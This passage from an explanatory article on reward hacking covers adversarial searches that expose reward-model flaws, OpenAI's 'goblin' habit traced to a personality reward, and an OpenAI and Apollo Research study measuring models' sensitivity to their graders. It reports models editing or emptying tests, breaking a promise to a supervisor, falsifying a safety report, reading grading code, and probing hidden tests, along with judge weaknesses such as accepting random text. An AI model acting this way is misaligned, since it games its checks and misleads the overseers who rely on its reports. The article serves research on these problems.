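The researchers keep only the answers on which the disagreement is unusually large. They pair each one with a better-than-average ordinary answer, label the ordinary answer as preferred, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. Then they train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

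In a controlled test, the researchers attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold check. They counted a strict success when an answer scored above average with the attacked model but extremely low with the gold model. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. An ordinary policy trained against the attacked model for three times as long as was best for quality produced such an answer on only 1.3% of prompts.

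A search aimed at a judge's flaws can thus find many that ordinary training misses. The comparison doesn't show what an exploration bonus would do, because the attacker earned its reward by finding flaws. It also had four attempts at each prompt, and the researchers used the one with the largest disagreement.

The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Some of the answers that fooled them had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

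Policies could train against the repaired reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. But each round of repair requires both a new attacker and a new reward model.

The method can't find a flaw that both reward models share, because the attacker gets little reward for an answer that both score highly. In the controlled test, the two models were trained on the same labels, so the search would have missed any bias in those labels. The method could miss errors like Zhou's wrong answers, which fooled judges from several developers. The automatic labels can also be wrong, since an unusual but good answer that the second model happens to score low would enter the training data as a bad one.

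Human labellers could catch both kinds of mistake. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested searching for answers on which a reward model and people disagree, but they did not try this in that work. Bukharin and colleagues, who note the suggestion, consider such a search too expensive and difficult because people would have to check the answers it found.

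## What OpenAI found in its own models

Most of the policies described so far were small models trained specifically to study exploitation. In 2026 OpenAI published two findings from its own, much larger training runs. In one, a reward for a playful tone led ChatGPT to mention goblins far too often. In the other, a model became more responsive during training to what it predicted its judge would reward.

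### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

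The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from conversations without it.

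OpenAI suspected that its personality training was responsible. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained a creature word with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for scoring outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. OpenAI did not publish the average difference or say what kind of system gave the scores. The judge was presumably a model, since a simple program can hardly detect whether a text is playful. Even a small difference could have affected training, because in a method like GRPO, a small bonus can determine which of several answers training reinforces when their scores are otherwise close.

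### How the word spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the word became five times as common in Nerdy answers, it would also become about five times as common in other answers, though from a much lower starting point. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in others.

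OpenAI also describes a second route, through the reuse of the model's own answers:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The policy starts to use the word more often.
4. Developers select some of the policy's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The fine-tuned model uses the word even more readily, and its answers can become examples in turn.

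From the fourth step on, the word can spread without any further reward. Imitation makes every word of an example more probable, whether or not it contributed to the high score. The model therefore starts the next round of reinforcement learning already more likely to use the word. Lyu and colleagues created a similar effect on purpose when they seeded their policies with fake answers.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had. Training on reused examples would produce this increase, but GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have influenced it directly. OpenAI reported no comparison run without the reused examples, which would be needed to separate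 the two effects.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. (They are not the group that tested judges with empty strings.) They fine-tuned small open models on answers containing "goblin", always with the same system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. They then tested the models with other system prompts.

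When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60% of answers with the training prompt and in 51% of answers with others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit appeared mostly with that prompt, where the word was 62 percentage points more common than with others. Across four habits, the researchers found that the training spread further when the training prompt kept the model's internal activations close to their default state.

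The playful-mentor result seems to conflict with what happened in ChatGPT, where a habit learned with a playful persona spread beyond it. Training history may explain the difference. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt and then trained it further with other prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and the other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Starting with a different habit, also taught without a system prompt, increased the later spread too, though by varying amounts. A commercial model goes through many rounds of training. If some of the answers OpenAI reused appeared without the Nerdy instruction, training on them would have taught the habit directly to the default ChatGPT. OpenAI does not say whether any appeared without it.

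The same researchers found a way to limit the spread of such habits beyond the training prompt. They added a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured only on answers written with the default prompt. The goblin rate with other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, while the rate with the training prompt stayed above 60%.

They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, on programming problems where Qwen3-4B could pass by writing its own empty test. Without the penalty, the policy cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, including 54% when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating but lost most of that gain. The grader in this experiment was a program with one known loophole. Ordinary KL penalties failed against the model judge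 in Liu and colleagues' study, and nobody has tried the new penalty against a model judge.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. For later training, OpenAI dealt with the source by removing the reward that favored creature words, and it also filtered examples containing those words out of the data. The filter depends on a list of words that somebody has already noticed, so it could miss a similar tic with different words.

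These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI employees began testing it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to the system prompt. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes it as a ban on "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. The ban appeared twice in the prompt. An instruction like this suppresses the habit in one product but leaves it in the weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the ban.

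### A blind spot or a mislearned style

The policy exploited a bias in its judge, in the sense that the judge gave extra credit for a word that had little to do with quality and the policy used the word more. The case resembles the experiments in which Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added a reward for particular words, although here the reward was unintended.

But a judge has a blind spot when it rewards bad answers, and it isn't clear that the answers mentioning goblins were bad. The instruction asked for playful language, and a goblin in a metaphor is playful. OpenAI says a single one could be charming. Its account also doesn't establish reward hacking, because it includes no gold check on the quality of Nerdy answers.

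Most of the trouble came from repetition and from mentions of goblins appearing where nobody had asked for a playful style. A judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect repetition across thousands of conversations, and the Nerdy reward didn't score answers in the settings where the habit spread. The goblins are therefore better described as a mislearned style that began with a small bias in the reward. A more accurate judge of individual answers might have prevented it only if instructed to penalize a favorite word.

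Nothing in the goblin case suggests that the model was trying to please its judge. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips* argues that such behavior requires only reward signals and parameters shared between settings, not a strategy, which is a fair reading of the case. OpenAI's other finding concerns models that do take their judge into account.

### Measuring reward-seeking

OpenAI worked on this with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper uses "grader" to mean any automatic process that scores or monitors the model, so the term covers both judges and programs that run tests.

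Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary for OpenAI's research blog, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit. Such a model hacks its reward without considering the grader. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behavior, which makes it hard to tell from a model that aims to do what its developers intend.

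One model was asked for a random odd number, and stray text beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Such tests are unreliable because a capable model may recognize them as tests. In another example, a model sided with the user because it thought the real graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides, that treated an invented fact as true, and fine-tuned the model on them. The documents described what a grader or another party preferred but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to copy.

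Teaching a model only that graders reward a certain style was not enough to show whether it was trying to please them. If the model started to use the style, it may have concluded that users like it too. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, decided that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

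The final design makes the parties disagree. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Both then write programs, and the measure is

grader gap = (share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share using comprehensions when users prefer them).

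The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users. For the main comparisons, the researchers subtract the logits of the shares instead of the shares. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as one from 95% to 98%, so the effect still shows when a style is already very common.

The researchers used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. With six possible pairs, three aspects of coding style and two directions for each, they needed 36 fine-tuned copies of every version of the model.

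To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the favored party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already favored the grader and the user-pleasing version had moved away from it. That is plausible, but it means the direction of a gap is less reliable than a change in the gap.

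### How sensitivity changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained only the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the released product.

Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the three other parties grew between the first and last checkpoints. The estimated probability that the increase was real was above 99.9% in each case. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, although the preference for users over European law probably grew too (98%). However, on one set of tasks that combined programming with ethical dilemmas, the preference for the grader over users probably shrank.

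Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The new documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool to get the access it needed, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

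| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reading that the grader rewards finished tasks barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, but reading that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promises. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, possibly because both discuss honesty at length. In a second test, where the model could falsify a safety report, the two sets of documents again differed little in their effect on the early checkpoint and a lot in their effect on the late one.

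Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two open models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In GPT-OSS-120B, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently become more sensitive to graders in general.

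### Other explanations and limits

The late checkpoint may simply have used the documents more. It mentioned them in its reasoning more often than the early one, even when the two reasoned at similar length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled the invented preferences in its reasoning. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pair. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check relies on a small number of unusual cases.

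Another possibility is that a model that is better at programming associates code with graders more than with users or company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to code, but they have not run that test.

Training on the documents may also change more than the intended belief. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports preliminary evidence that documents merely discussing a model's tendency to hack its reward can raise or lower that tendency. Comparing two copies of the model removes side effects that both sets of documents share, but not those that differ between them.

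The trend comes from a single training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers usually fine-tuned only one copy per condition. They also had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked. If the method showed no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not tell whether the model wasn't seeking reward or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, their forum post about the study, one of the researchers expects that false documents may not work on models that are better at spotting inconsistencies.

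### What a policy could gain by modeling its judge

These experiments measured how a policy's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. It is reasonable to infer that reward-seeking could also help a policy find a weakness that nobody has told it about, but the experiments did not test this.

A policy that reasons about its judge can work out which flawed answers the judge is likely to accept and write one deliberately, without first finding it by chance. Its propensity to give such an answer would then depend on what it infers about the judge as well as on its habits, so an audit of its earlier answers could underestimate the risk. Such a policy might also adapt to a repaired judge as soon as it inferred what the repair changed, without needing new rewards.

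On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, early and late o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading code in up to a third of attempts. Højmark and colleagues also cite a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation group METR, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. The model was deliberately exploring the grader, and it needed no exploration bonus at that point to do so.

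Anthropic built a model that exploits biases in reward models, and further tests showed that this had become a general aim that carried over to new situations. Because Anthropic trained the model for this purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Understanding a judge would help a policy find some flaws more than others. The policy could predict that a judge favors confident language, or that it might accept text posing as the judge's own remarks, as in Kenton and colleagues' runs. It would have little basis for predicting that a judge accepts a lone "{" as the solution to a math problem. To find a flaw like that, it would still need luck or a way to test the judge repeatedly.
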